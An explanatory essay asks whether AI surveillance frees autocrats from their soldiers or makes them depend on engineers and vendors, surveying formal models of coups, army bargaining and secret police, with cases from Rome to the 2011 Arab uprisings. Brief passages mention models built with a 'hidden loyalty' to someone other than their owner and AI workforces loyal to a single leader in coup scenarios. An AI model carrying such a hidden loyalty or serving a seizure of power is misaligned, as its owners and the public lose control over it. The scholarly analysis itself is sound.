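# Does automating repression free autocrats from their soldiers, or make them depend on AI engineers and vendors?

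## Why rulers fear the people who repress for them

In an autocracy, citizens cannot vote out the ruler or small ruling group. Such a ruler stays in power partly through repression, using police and secret services to watch his opponents, break up their organisations, and jail or kill some of them. This takes many armed and well-informed people, any of whom may come to prefer a different ruler. Artificial intelligence may let him manage with fewer of them, because software can watch cameras and read messages, and machines may one day carry guns. But people also build, repair and supply the machines, so automating repression may free him from this dependence, or may only make him depend on engineers and companies instead of soldiers.

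Economists call the person who assigns a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. Their interests differ, and the principal sees only part of what the agent does. This creates a problem called moral hazard. For example, a driver with full insurance may park carelessly because the insurer pays for the damage and isn't there to watch. The problem is worse in repression because the agent has to be armed, and a general can use those arms to seize power. In *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, the political scientist Milan Svolik traces the problem to the resources that let soldiers suppress a ruler's opponents, which also let them act against the ruler.

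In a coup, people inside the state, usually officers, illegally seize power from its ruler. Steven Feldstein, a scholar of digital repression, told the Human Rights Foundation that coups were the most common way for autocrats to lose power from the Second World War to the late 1980s. Rulers respond with coup-proofing, measures that make a coup harder. They set up rival forces to check each other, rotate commanders before they can build a following, and recruit from their own family, region or sect. They also promote mediocre men over able ones, who are more useful but also more dangerous, and the state works badly as a result.

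### What a disloyal guard can do

A disloyal agent can seize power, bargain for privileges, stand aside in a crisis, or distort what the ruler knows. The Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguards, did all four. Engineers could do some of these more easily than others.

The Praetorian Guard's most notorious seizure of power came in 193. According to *Roman History* (translation of 1927) by Cassius Dio, who was a senator at the time, some two hundred guardsmen entered the palace with drawn swords and killed the emperor Pertinax, who had reigned for eighty-seven days. The Guard then auctioned his office. Two bidders, one inside the camp and one at its gates, pushed the price up to 20,000 sesterces per soldier, until Didius Julianus won by raising his offer by 5,000 in a single bid. Herodian's *History of the Roman Empire* blames the Guard's later revolts on the failure to punish the murder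 or stop the sale. Engineers have no armed force of their own, so they come close to this kind of power only if weapons take their orders from software they can alter, or if they join forces with somebody who has troops.

The bargaining had begun before the murder, when Pertinax won the Guard over by promising 12,000 sesterces a man. He then found only a million in the treasury, so he sold his predecessor's statues, horses and furniture to keep his word. Even so, a single remark about setting things right made the soldiers suspect that he would abolish their privileges. The force of such demands depends on what the agent could do if the ruler refused. Soldiers can threaten a coup, while engineers can threaten to leave and a company can threaten to end its service. The threats from engineers and companies are only as strong as the difficulty of replacing the people or the service.

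Soldiers can also bring down a ruler by doing nothing. As the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) points out in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the Guard brought down the emperor Nero in 68 by abandoning him for a rival, without having to kill him. Julianus, who had paid for his throne, kept it for little more than two months, and Herodian writes that everyone had deserted him by the time his killers found him. If soldiers stay in barracks while a crowd marches on the palace, the ruler can fall within hours. If engineers stay at home, the cameras keep recording and the software keeps matching faces, at least for a time. How long depends on how fast the system decays without maintenance and whether anyone can shut it down at once.

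Aelius Sejanus is the Roman model for distortion. Tacitus introduces him in *The Annals* as commander of the Praetorian cohorts under the emperor Tiberius. Sejanus wanted Tiberius to live away from Rome. In the passage that the website Classical Wisdom reprints, he reasons that he would then control access to the emperor, and that letters would pass through his hands, since soldiers carried most of them. An engineer might have a similar opportunity, which a common soldier lacked. Gunitsky imagines engineers who have made a deal with a challenger and let alerts arrive a few hours late, or make a recognition system fail at a bad moment. The ruler would struggle to catch them because he cannot judge such technical work. Gunitsky presents this as a possibility and reports no case of it.

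### The parts of an enforcement system

An enforcement system is the whole chain from sensors and data, through an AI model, to the people or machines that act on the model's output. Its maintainers are the engineers and data specialists who train, repair, update and monitor it. A vendor is any company that sells or rents out a part of it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems in use in democracies and autocracies. The two most relevant here are the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which police run in the Xinjiang region of China, and Sfera, the Moscow Metro's face-recognition system. Most of the six came from private vendors or from partnerships between vendors and the state. There is little public information on their design, so the sizes in this table are rough inferences from the kind of work involved.

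| Layer | Who is needed | How many | How replaceable | Usual employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and data | Installers, clerks, officials who file reports | Many | Easily | The state and domestic firms |
| Chips and cloud | Chip makers, data-centre operators | Few inside the country | Chip makers hardly at all; operators with effort | Foreign firms, for most states |
| Trained model | Machine-learning engineers | Few | With difficulty | Domestic firms in a few states, foreign firms elsewhere |
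| Thresholds and dashboards | Officials who set rules, analysts who read alerts | Few to set rules, many to read alerts | Easily, as far as skill goes | Mostly the state |
| Updates and repair | Maintainers who know the particular system | Few | Slowly | Vendors or the state |
| Action | Police, soldiers, operators of armed machines | The most | One by one easily, all at once not | The state |

In Xinjiang the authorities combine biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores, according to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*. Sania and colleagues also list medical and utility records and a database of second-hand cars. Some of the data comes from clerical work, since officials can enter reports on residents who donate to a mosque or preach without permission. No single clerk has leverage over the ruler, but together they can mislead him. *The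 Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how local officials adjust their reports to suit their superiors, suppressing them when superiors want calm and inflating them when superiors want vigilance.

Large models run on specialised processors, usually in data centres, and only a few countries can make the most advanced chips. A state can keep using chips it owns even if their maker opposes the regime, but a provider can cut off computing that the state rents. The United Arab Emirates plans to hand much of its government's work to AI, and Gunitsky notes that two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate its giant new data centre in Abu Dhabi.

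A trained model is a large set of numbers that engineers adjust, example by example, until the output is useful. A face-recognition model, for instance, converts each photograph into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for faces already on file. Building a strong model takes scarce skill. Gunitsky writes that private companies build the leading models even in China, and he expects most autocracies to rent theirs from abroad. They could instead use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing consent. The ruler would still need people to run it. He must also worry about a hidden loyalty, which means that somebody has built the model to serve a person other than its official owner.

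Some automated repression needs very little technical expertise. Sania and colleagues report that investigators found IJOP, a policing system used in Xinjiang, marked people for detention based on simple written rules rather than a model's predictions. In a system like that, the official who writes the rules may matter more than any engineer.

A predictive model typically produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a person counts as a risk. Anastasopoulos and Lian show how much this choice matters. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is right 99 per cent of the time about both threats and innocent people. It will flag nearly all of the ten, but also 1 per cent of everyone else, or about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alert in a thousand is genuine. If officials raise the threshold until false alarms fall tenfold,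 they still have about a thousand to check and will probably miss some of the ten.

So either a large staff sorts the alerts, which loses much of the speed and savings of automation, or the police arrest mostly the wrong people. Whoever sets the threshold, or picks the hundred names that reach the minister, shapes what the ruler knows. That person doesn't have to be an engineer. During a banking scandal in the Chinese province of Henan in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest.

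When people know that software is monitoring them, they invent new slang, change their routes and move to other platforms. A model trained on their earlier behaviour then becomes less accurate, and maintainers must retrain it. This work never ends, so the regime cannot buy a system and dismiss the builders. Gunitsky thinks a few engineers are enough to run such a system. But a regime cannot know in advance which engineers it will need, or train substitutes quickly, so in his account it has to keep the whole pool of talent they come from.

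By 2022 police had detained 141 Moscow residents for protesting after Sfera identified them, and officers had to stop each one in person. Police can handle work on that scale, but Svolik observes that they lack the numbers to put down an uprising of several tens of thousands of people. A dictator needs soldiers for that. He can replace any one soldier, but not a whole division on the day it refuses to move. Armed drones would reduce the number of soldiers he needs, but the drones' operators, mechanics and programmers would gain part of the soldiers' power to refuse.

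### Four possible answers

Automation might remove the hazard, reduce it, leave it with the police who make the arrests, or pass it to maintainers and vendors. The outcome may differ between countries or between layers of one system.

The argument that automation can free rulers from this dependence assumes machines that only the ruler can redirect. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider an AI workforce that is loyal to a single leader. A regime would support the argument if it cut both its armed personnel and its technical staff, then survived a mass uprising or a walkout by the remaining staff without conceding anything to the people who serve it. Years without unrest would be weak evidence, because until someone gives the order to shoot, soldiers who would refuse look the same as soldiers who would obey.

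A more modest claim is that automation reduces the danger rulers face from the people who repress for them. An essay from the Washington think tank CNAS (2020) argued that digital tools let a regime watch more people with far fewer resources, since software doesn't have to be paid. Rulers can also use these tools on their own staff. Nagawa, in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026), expects autocrats to use AI to root out officials who work slowly, leak or refuse orders. Better preventive repression, which disrupts opponents before they can organise, would also help the ruler because fewer crises would require soldiers. If this claim is right, police numbers or the army's privileges should fall after a regime installs such a system, while its opponents remain no freer than before. A smaller headcount alone would not prove that the ruler is safer, because two hundred men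 were enough to kill Pertinax, and a small staff that nobody can replace may have more bargaining power than a large one.

Lian argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026) that a regime that can watch people still needs henchmen to enforce its rule, and they can shirk, defect or disobey. Evidence for this would come from uprisings in which the cameras and models worked throughout but the ruler's fate still depended on whether armed men followed orders.

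Gunitsky argues that the hazard passes to the technicians, whom he and the security researcher Bruce Schneier call "digital praetorians". Evidence for this would be maintainers or vendors winning concessions by threatening to withdraw, or a system failing because they did withdraw, with real harm to the ruler. If an engineer emigrates and the system keeps running as before, that is evidence of the opposite. Distortion is the hardest part to observe. A coup is public almost by definition, but an alert that arrives three hours late looks like an ordinary fault, and a ruler who learned that it wasn't one would have good reason to keep quiet.

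## Formal models of soldiers as repressors

*Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships* (Svolik 2012) contrasts Latin America, where soldiers helped to install or remove roughly two of every three leaders between 1946 and 2008, with the Communist dictatorships of Eastern Europe, which kept firm control of their armies for most of their existence. Moral hazard alone cannot explain the difference, because rulers in both regions armed soldiers who could have turned on them.

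Political scientists and economists have tried to explain the difference with formal models. Such a model specifies who acts, in what order, what each side knows and what each side wants. The modeler then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. The models below all start from the danger of arming soldiers. They differ on whether a stronger enemy makes those soldiers more or less dangerous to the ruler.

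### Svolik's bargain between ruler and army

In the model in *Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013), people excluded from power may try to overthrow the government. Only the army can defeat a mass opposition that is organised and potentially violent, so the government must decide how much money, weaponry and independence to give it. If the threat has size R and the army has resources r, the army defeats the masses with probability r/(r + R), so an army whose resources equal the threat wins half the time. Increasing r makes the army more likely to defeat the masses, but it also raises the chance that a coup would succeed, from zero when the army has no resources towards certainty when it is very strong.

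In return for its help, the army demands a say in policy, and the two sides strike a bargain that lets the government follow its preferred policy in some circumstances but requires it to adopt the army's in others. The government would rather have its own way every time, and it knows more about policy than the generals do. If it cuts the military budget and says that the treasury is empty, the generals can't tell whether this is true or whether the government is breaking the bargain. They then either accept the cut or attempt a coup, which may lead to prison or execution if it fails.

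Knowt's *Contracting on Violence*, a set of study notes on the article, lists the government's payoffs for each outcome. If the army defeats the masses, the government gets 1 if it keeps to the compromise, or a larger amount, g, if it has its own way. It gets nothing if a coup succeeds. In every case it also spends r on the army, and if the masses win it loses a further R.

Even a ruler who has no coup to fear accepts some risk of losing to the masses. He weighs the cost of one more unit of resources for the army against the better odds it buys, so he chooses an army of size r = √(R(g + R)) − R, where R is the threat from the masses. If having his own way is worth a quarter more than the compromise (g = 1.25), he chooses an army of about 0.36 when the threat is 0.25, and 0.5 when the threat is 1. Because the army grows by less than half while the threat grows fourfold, his chance of beating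 the masses drops from about 59 per cent to 33.

The army may also attempt a coup. While the threat from the masses is small, the ruler can give the army everything he wants it to have and it will still be too weak to rebel, so he always follows his preferred policy and the generals tolerate it. As the threat grows, he reaches a point where a slightly stronger army would find a coup worth trying. For a while he holds the army at the largest size that is still harmless and lets the danger from the masses rise. Once that danger is great enough, he arms the soldiers properly and accepts that they may use the arms against him.

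From then on neither side can behave predictably. If the generals never intervened, the government would cheat, and if they always intervened, it would stop cheating and the coups would have no purpose. So the generals must intervene just often enough that the government gains nothing by cheating. The government gets 1 if it keeps the bargain and g if it cheats, unless a coup follows and succeeds, in which case it gets 0. If b is the chance that the generals attempt a coup and s is the chance that the attempt succeeds, the two options are equally good for the government when 1 = g(1 − bs), which gives b = (g − 1)/(gs).

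If s is a coup's chance of success and g is 1.25, the generals have to attempt a coup in 0.2/s of the cases where they might have been cheated. That is 80 per cent of cases if a coup would succeed a quarter of the time, 40 per cent if it would succeed half the time, and 25 per cent if it would succeed 80 per cent of the time. A strong army rarely has to act because the government takes its threats seriously, and a very weak army never acts. The coups come from armies in between, which are strong enough to try but too weak for the threat alone to stop the government from cheating. Since the army's strength rises with the size of the mass threat, open intervention is most likely when that threat is moderate, just past the point where the ruler gives way.

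Svolik names three resulting relationships between a ruler and his army. Under "perfect political control", the ruler either doesn't need soldiers for repression at home or deliberately keeps them weak. In "brinkmanship bargaining", the two sides threaten and test each other. Both would rather avoid a coup, but each gains by risking one. Under "military tutelage", the ruler needs the army so badly that he concedes whatever it asks for.

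In 1936, Cuba was under the army's tutelage. President Miguel Mariano Gómez criticised the army's swollen budget and vetoed a bill that gave it a larger role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach Gómez. Congress complied because it expected a coup if it refused, and the next president did not challenge the army. A count of coups would miss this case, even though the army had forced a president from office.

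Svolik's example of brinkmanship is Pakistan under an elected government. In 1998 the army chief, Jehangir Karamat, proposed a council that would have given the army a permanent role in security policy, in which he included the economy. The prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, who had recently won by a landslide, forced him to resign. A year later, when Sharif was less popular and had lost a war with India, he took much the same gamble by trying to dismiss Karamat's successor, Pervez Musharraf. This time the army deposed Sharif.

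### What the large-sample test can support

To test the model, Svolik assembled data on 738 authoritarian leaders in 139 countries between 1946 and 2002. According to Knowt, the military was involved in the entry to power of 291 of them (about 39 per cent) and the exit of 248 (about 34 per cent). Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* that almost half of all leadership changes in dictatorships from 1946 to 2008 involved the military.

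Nobody can directly measure how much a regime has to fear from its people, so Svolik used economic inequality as a proxy. He reasoned that the wider the gap between rich and poor, the more the excluded stand to gain from revolt. He measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 100 when one person has all of it, and with the Theil statistic. In his data, the Gini coefficient ranges from 18 (Bulgaria, 1968) to 68 (Sierra Leone, 1989), and the Theil statistic from 20 (Czechoslovakia, 1988) to 60 (South Africa, 1993).

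Svolik then estimated how the probability of military intervention changes with inequality, using logistic regression, a standard method for events that either happen or don't. He gave each country its own baseline, since some have more coups than their circumstances would suggest. Greece had one of the highest baselines and Mexico one of the lowest. He also accounted for income, growth, trade, exports of fuel and ore, ethnic divisions, war, democratic neighbours, the Cold War and whether the leader was himself a soldier. Adding a squared term for inequality, which lets the estimated curve bend, improved the fit. Intervention became more likely as inequality rose, up to a point, and then less likely. This pattern was statistically significant under both measures of inequality and different measures of intervention.

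The model implies this hump, and a simpler theory in which more conflict always means more coups would not. But inequality is a poor proxy for what Svolik wanted to measure, since a very unequal country may have a cowed and scattered population, and a fairly equal one may be close to revolt. Many of the inequality figures were also missing, and he filled the gaps by extending trends and by statistical imputation.

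Another doubt is that Communist regimes dominate the equal end of the scale. Communist parties worked hard to control their armies. The Soviet Union did so for seven decades, and Mao Zedong made it a principle that the Party commands the gun. These armies may have stayed out of politics because of party organisation within the ranks rather than equality. Knowt lists no control for Communist rule, and the separate baselines for countries account for some of this difference but perhaps not all of it. The test is decent evidence that the relationship is hump-shaped, but weaker evidence that Svolik's bargain produces the hump.

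The model helps explain why coups recur in the same countries. An army that gains weapons and privileges during an emergency keeps them afterward and defends them. Hosni Mubarak in Egypt and Bashar al-Assad in Syria inherited armies that were already indispensable, so they never decided how powerful those armies should be.

### Tunisia, Egypt and Syria in 2011

In late 2010 and 2011, mass protests spread through the Arab world and overwhelmed the police in several dictatorships. Each ruler then had to turn to his soldiers, whose loyalty is not tested this way in quiet years.

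Tunisia's two presidents since independence, Habib Bourguiba and Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, had kept their army small, poorly equipped and out of politics. Soldiers could not join even the ruling party, and when some tried to take part in its 1979 congress, Bourguiba stayed away and sacked the defence minister. The presidents relied on internal security forces for repression. They called out the army only in emergencies, such as a general strike in 1978 and bread riots in 1984, and the troops returned to barracks immediately afterwards. Both presidents fit the case in Svolik's model where a ruler keeps the army too small to threaten him and accepts a greater risk of mass unrest.

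Keeping soldiers weak protected Ben Ali from a coup for decades, but the policy failed within weeks once protests began. When the protests outgrew the security forces, he ordered the army to help. Its chief of staff, Rachid Ammar, refused, and Ben Ali fled abroad in January 2011. The policy had given soldiers no stake in his survival. They had few privileges to protect and had rarely taken part in repression, so they had little reason to shoot.

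Egypt's army had been the mainstay of the regime since a group of officers overthrew the monarchy in 1952. It ran its own businesses, which Svolik compares to the cash gifts that Roman emperors gave the Praetorian Guard. The army declined to put down the protests, and Mubarak fell. But the generals then took over the government themselves. They proposed constitutional principles that would have given them sole control of the army's budget and a veto over laws affecting the army.

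Syria's army was just as central to its regime and fought for it. Svolik attributes the difference to recruitment. The Assads had filled the key security posts with members of their own minority sect, the Alawites. Many officers expected their whole community to fall with Assad, so they stood to lose far more than their privileges. Favouring one sect is a common form of coup-proofing, and in Syria it also gave officers a reason to fight for the regime.

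These cases support part of the theory, since a politically marginal army stood aside while two powerful armies acted to protect their interests. But the powerful armies of Egypt and Syria took opposite sides, so an army's strength alone doesn't predict which side it will take. To explain that choice, Svolik has to add what officers expected to happen to them under the next regime, which his formal model of the bargain with the government leaves out.

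Svolik also explained these events after they had happened, which is easier than forecasting them. But in the same essay he expected elected governments in Egypt to be even more tempted than most dictators to engage in brinkmanship with the army, because popular support would encourage them to assert their authority. In July 2013 the army removed Mohamed Morsi, the country's first freely elected president.

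### What it costs to keep soldiers loyal

Soldiers in Svolik's model bargain over policy, whereas *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni 2007) focuses on their pay. In its model, poorer citizens outnumber a rich elite. Under democracy the citizens would vote for public services at the elite's expense, so an elite in power may want an army to prevent democracy. Soldiers come from the same population as everyone else and produce nothing while they serve. If they seize the government, they can tax the country for their own benefit.

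The elite has three strategies:

- It can do without repression and let democracy come.
- It can repress the citizens and pay the soldiers enough to make a coup unattractive.
- It can repress the citizens, pay the soldiers no more than it must, and live with the risk of a coup.

The higher pay is an efficiency wage: pay above a person's outside option (what he could earn elsewhere), set high enough that he would lose more from dismissal than he would gain from betrayal. Ordinary employers pay efficiency wages so that workers they can't watch will fear dismissal, while the elite here pays them so that soldiers will prefer a safe salary to the risk of trying to seize power.

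In a simplified model, the elite can keep a soldier loyal only if his wage is at least the chance that a coup succeeds multiplied by what he would earn if it did. Suppose he would earn 20 a year as a civilian and 100 a year under a military dictatorship. A coup succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and if it fails he gets nothing ever again. A coup is then worth 40 a year to him on average, so the elite must pay him at least 40. He would have taken the job for 20, so the elite pays each soldier an extra 20 a year to prevent a rebellion. Better weapons raise the chance of success, and a richer state raises what a successful coup would pay, so either one raises the wage the elite must pay.

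This only works if soldiers believe that the wage will keep coming. An elite that depends on repression can convince them, because it will need them next year as much as it does now. A new democracy can't, because it has inherited an army it doesn't want, and the soldiers know that it will shrink the army as soon as it safely can.

With the same numbers, if the soldier values next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's, a lasting income of 40 a year is worth 400 to him today, the same as the coup. If he expects the democracy to dismiss him after one year, his civilian income from then on is worth 180. To match the coup, the government would have to pay him 220 in that single year rather than 40 a year, more than twice what he would get as a member of a ruling junta. Many governments could not afford this, so the coup goes ahead even though both sides might have preferred a lasting bargain.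 In the model, Acemoglu and colleagues find that a dictatorship that builds a large army may leave its democratic successor to face the coup. The Egyptian generals' demand in 2011 to control their own budget can be read as an attempt to secure future payments that no elected government could credibly promise.

Inequality affects the elite's choice among the three strategies. When inequality is low, the elite does better to accept democracy than to pay for an army, because democracy won't redistribute much. When inequality is high and the army is effective, the elite builds the army and pays the efficiency wage. But high inequality also makes the elite more likely to fail to keep the soldiers loyal, which is another way military rule can arise. This is in tension with Svolik's finding that military intervention becomes rarer at the highest levels of inequality. In his model, a very strong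 army gets what it wants by threats and seldom has to intervene, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues put more weight on the temptation to take power.

Oil and minerals increase what soldiers can gain by seizing power. If the soldier in the example could expect 200 a year from a regime that controlled an oil field, the wage needed to keep him loyal would double to 80. An elite with oil also has more money to pay him and more reason to hold on to power, so the overall effect on the elite's own regime is ambiguous. Acemoglu and colleagues find that resource wealth does make democracies more vulnerable to coups.

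In the model, an elite creates an army without buying its loyalty when the wages required would exceed what the elite expects to lose from a coup. Acemoglu and colleagues point to coups against civilian elites or monarchs, including Thailand in 1932, Egypt in 1952 and Panama in 1968. They also suggest, more speculatively, that some elites quietly welcome military rule. In the early 1930s, the Peruvian upper classes were so frightened of a revolutionary movement that they backed a colonel's coup.

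### Does a dangerous enemy make soldiers loyal?

In the models so far, the ruler faces what scholars call the guardianship dilemma: a force strong enough to protect him is also strong enough to remove him. The greater the threat from rebels or foreign enemies, the stronger the force he needs and the more dangerous it is to him. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev challenged this reasoning in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015). They pointed out that a general who overthrows the ruler also inherits the ruler's enemies, so he has to win both the coup and the fight against them.

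Suppose power is worth 100 to a general and his coup would succeed half the time, but he would then have to defeat rebels to keep power. If he would defeat weak rebels nine times in ten, a coup against the ruler is worth 45 to him when the rebels are weak. If he would defeat strong rebels only three times in ten, it is worth 15 when they are strong. If the ruler offers him 30 for staying loyal, whatever happens afterwards, he will attempt a coup only if the rebels are weak. A ruler who knows how serious the threat is can therefore build up his army in an emergency with less fear of a coup.

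But the ruler has to judge the threat correctly. If he believes the rebels are strong, he may think 20 is enough to keep the general loyal. The general, who has seen the rebels up close and knows they are weak, values a coup at 45 and attempts one. McMahon and Slantchev argue that the danger to the ruler comes from this kind of disagreement about the threat, and that he is comparatively safe when the threat is severe but both men understand it.

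Their conclusion depends on when the general is paid. Few rulers can pay a loyal general after the rebels have taken the capital. If he gets his 30 only when the regime survives, loyalty is worth 27 against weak rebels and 9 against strong ones, but the coup is worth more in both cases. Facing strong rebels instead of weak ones reduces the value of both choices in the same proportion. Strong rebels make loyalty the better choice only if the coup itself would damage the army, for example by setting one regiment against another. If that damage cut the general's chance of beating the strong rebels to one in ten, the coup would be worth 5 to him and loyalty 9.

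Even then, the general has another option. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, the political scientist Jack Paine lets him side with the rebellion or give way to it. If the rebels would leave him in a modest post worth 20, he does better to desert than to fight for 9 or seize power for 5. If they would hang him, he fights on. The same rebel threat that deterred him from a coup can therefore lead him to desert, so measures that prevent coups will not necessarily prevent desertion.

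Paine's model fits the 2011 uprisings better than a theory confined to coups. Ammar could end Ben Ali's rule by refusing an order, without capturing the palace. Syrian officers could also have refused, but they expected to suffer under the rebels, so most of the armed forces' leadership stayed with Assad. Paine's model includes soldiers' expectations of how they would fare under the opposition, which Svolik had to bring in from outside his own model.

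Before Paine, the 2014 working paper *Regime Spoiler or Regime Pawn* had already modeled soldiers who can stand aside. In its model, an autocrat divides the country's wealth among himself, the army and the citizens. If the citizens revolt, the army may crush them or remain passive. Under certain conditions, the only equilibrium of the kind the paper studies has no coups, but the citizens revolt in every period. An autocrat who faces no coups may therefore still be far from secure.

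### What the models assume about soldiers

The results depend on how each model represents soldiers. The table lists each model's assumptions about the number of agents, what their weapons can do, and what each player can observe.

| Model | Number of agents | Weapons | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svolik | One army that acts as a unit | The same resources serve repression and coups | Everyone sees a coup; the army can't tell whether the government has cheated |
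| Acemoglu and colleagues | Many paid soldiers with a common interest in a coup | Enough to hold down the citizens and perhaps to seize the state | Coups are open; the difficulty lies in promises of future pay |
| McMahon and Slantchev | One military agent | Needed against both the ruler and his enemies | Ruler and army may judge the enemy's strength differently |
| Paine | One military agent | Useful for defence or a coup, and its absence can be decisive | A coup or a refusal to defend the ruler is open |

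Treating an army as one person makes a coup look easier than it is. A plotter has to find out which other officers would join him, and any of them may report him. Svolik recognises that intervening can expose political divisions within the forces, but his model includes this only as part of the cost of intervening. The number of soldiers matters most directly in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, where the elite pays the extra wage to each soldier. They also caution in their footnotes that a smaller or weaker force is not always safer, since weaker militaries are sometimes harder to control.

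In these models, a soldier who lacks the weapons to take power and cannot endanger the ruler by standing aside would have no bargaining power and would earn only what he could get elsewhere.

These models differ most from textbook moral hazard in what the ruler can see. In the textbook case, the principal can't see what the agent is doing, but here the ruler can easily recognise a coup. In Svolik's model, it is the army that lacks information, because only the ruler knows whether he has broken their bargain. The problem in all of this work is that no court can enforce a deal between the ruler and his agents. Gehlbach and colleagues note that in the extreme case no binding commitments are possible under dictatorship. None of the four models includes an agent who stays at his post, draws his pay and quietly misleads the ruler. Political scientists have studied such agents separately, mostly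 in work on the secret police.

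## Formal models of secret police and trusted subordinates

A secret police chief may command few troops, but he matters because he knows who the ruler's opponents are and what they plan, and because the ruler learns most of this from him. The ruler also has trouble judging how well the chief's officers work. If a year passes quietly, they may have broken up ten plots before the plotters could organise, or they may have taken bribes while nobody plotted.

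Using data on dictatorships since the Second World War, Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl found fewer anti-regime protests where a secret police existed, which they attribute to intelligence gathering and to citizens' fear of taking part. This correlation could understate the effect of secret police, because rulers who expect trouble are more likely to create them, or overstate it, because regimes that create them probably frighten people in other ways too.

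### Influence and bribes

Tiberiu Dragu and Adam Przeworski modelled the relationship between a ruler and his secret police in *Preventive Repression* (2018). The security agent in their model can profit from "politics", using his position to gain influence, which reduces what the ruler gets from holding power. He can also profit from "corruption", such as taking bribes from businessmen, which does not directly reduce the ruler's gains. They still conclude that ruler and agent are both better off, and the ruler is more likely to survive, when politics is the agent's only opportunity than when he can choose between the two.

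A much simpler example than their model shows how this can happen. Suppose power is worth 100 to a ruler. A police chief who works hard keeps him in power nine times out of ten, and one who neglects the job does so five times out of ten. The chief dislikes the effort of hard work as much as he would dislike losing 10. The ruler first decides how much of his 100 to concede to the chief, who collects it only if the ruler survives. The chief then decides whether to work hard. A share of 25 is just enough to get him to do so, because hard work and neglect are then both worth 12.5 to him on average. The ruler keeps 75 and survives nine times out of ten, which is worth 67.5 to him on average. If he conceded nothing, the chief would neglect the job, and the ruler would have an even chance of keeping 100, which is worth 50.

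Now suppose that a chief who neglects his job can collect bribes worth 10. The bribes take nothing from the ruler, but the share that would keep the chief working doubles to 50, and paying it would leave the ruler with 45 on average. So the ruler does better to concede nothing and accept an even chance of falling. The chief gets 10 in bribes instead of 12.5. Both are worse off because the chief has no way to promise that he won't take bribes.

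The bribes do this much damage because the chief keeps them even if the ruler falls. If he lost them along with his post, a share of 37.5 would keep him working, and the ruler would still gain by paying it. So in this example, a ruler who can afford the share can control a chief who wants influence, because influence over a fallen ruler is worthless. The ruler has less control over a chief with money in a foreign bank. This reasoning fails if the chief can take power himself, because he could then gain from the ruler's fall.

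*Strength in Numbers* (Dragu and Gieczewski, 2024) models how an agent's effort to protect a regime depends on how much stolen money he would lose if the regime fell. A ruler sets a security budget, B. The agent spends part of it, S, on protecting the regime and steals the rest. The regime survives with probability αS, where α is the agent's competence, and the ruler can observe neither α nor S. If the regime falls, the agent loses a fraction γ of what he stole and keeps the remainder, perhaps because it is abroad. His best choice is S = B/2 − (1 − γ)/(2αγ), or zero if that is negative. Even an agent who would lose everything steals half the budget, because he protects the regime to keep what he steals, and spending the whole budget on security would leave him nothing to keep.

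In this example, the ruler has wealth of 1 and knows that the agent is fully competent (α = 1). If the agent would lose all his takings in a collapse, the ruler's best security budget is 50 per cent of his wealth, and 25 per cent of his wealth ends up as real protection. If a fifth of the takings is safe abroad, the best budget rises to 62.5 per cent, but real protection falls to about 19 per cent. If a third is safe, the figures are 75 and 12.5 per cent. If half is safe, no budget the ruler can afford buys any protection.

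Higher spending can therefore go with weaker security. Dragu and Gieczewski's examples are Russia's army in 2022 and the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which grew throughout the 1980s to become the largest in the world relative to population. In October 1989 its local offices ignored an order to begin mass arrests. The two cases illustrate the argument but don't test it, and Stasi officers may have disobeyed because they thought the regime was finished, regardless of how much they had stolen. Still, the result is a reason not to judge automation by budgets. If a regime spends less on security after it buys surveillance software, the software may have replaced officers, or the ruler may have agents who steal less.

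### Why a clever adviser is dangerous

In Dragu and Gieczewski's model, a competent agent helps the ruler in two ways. He gets more protection from each unit of money, and he chooses to spend more on protection because the spending does more to preserve his own takings. Most work on trusted subordinates instead concludes that rulers face a loyalty-competence trade-off, because able subordinates are both more useful and more dangerous.

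According to Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies was Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers*. A vizier was the chief minister of a Muslim ruler such as the Ottoman sultan. The dictator in the model chooses a vizier, knowing that an outside enemy may later try to overthrow him. The vizier estimates the enemy's strength and decides whether to change sides. If he backs an enemy who fails, the dictator punishes him. A competent vizier is better at telling strong enemies from weak ones, so he can better judge when betrayal would benefit him.

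Suppose that loyalty is worth 30 to a vizier, a successful betrayal 100, and a failed one nothing, because he is executed. One enemy in five is strong enough to win with his help, and none can win without it. A clever vizier recognises a strong enemy and joins him. A mediocre vizier is no more honest, but he can't tell which enemies are strong, so betrayal is worth only 20 to him on average and he stays loyal.

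Whether talent is worth this risk depends on how secure the ruler is, which is why weak rulers surround themselves with mediocre men. Suppose power is worth 100 to a ruler with a mediocre vizier and 110 with a clever one. If one enemy in five is strong, the clever vizier leaves him an 80 per cent chance of keeping power, worth 88 on average, so he chooses the mediocre one. If only one enemy in twenty is strong, the average rises to 104.5, and he hires the clever one.

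The ruler can't easily buy the clever vizier's loyalty. He could promise him a fortune, but he would have little reason to pay it once the enemy was dead. Threatening to execute the vizier works no better, because the ruler can carry out the threat only if he survives.

One of the two economists later summarised the argument in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013). He called it a "toy model", which, like the simplified atoms of school physics, gives a rough idea of how something works but is often no use for precise forecasts.

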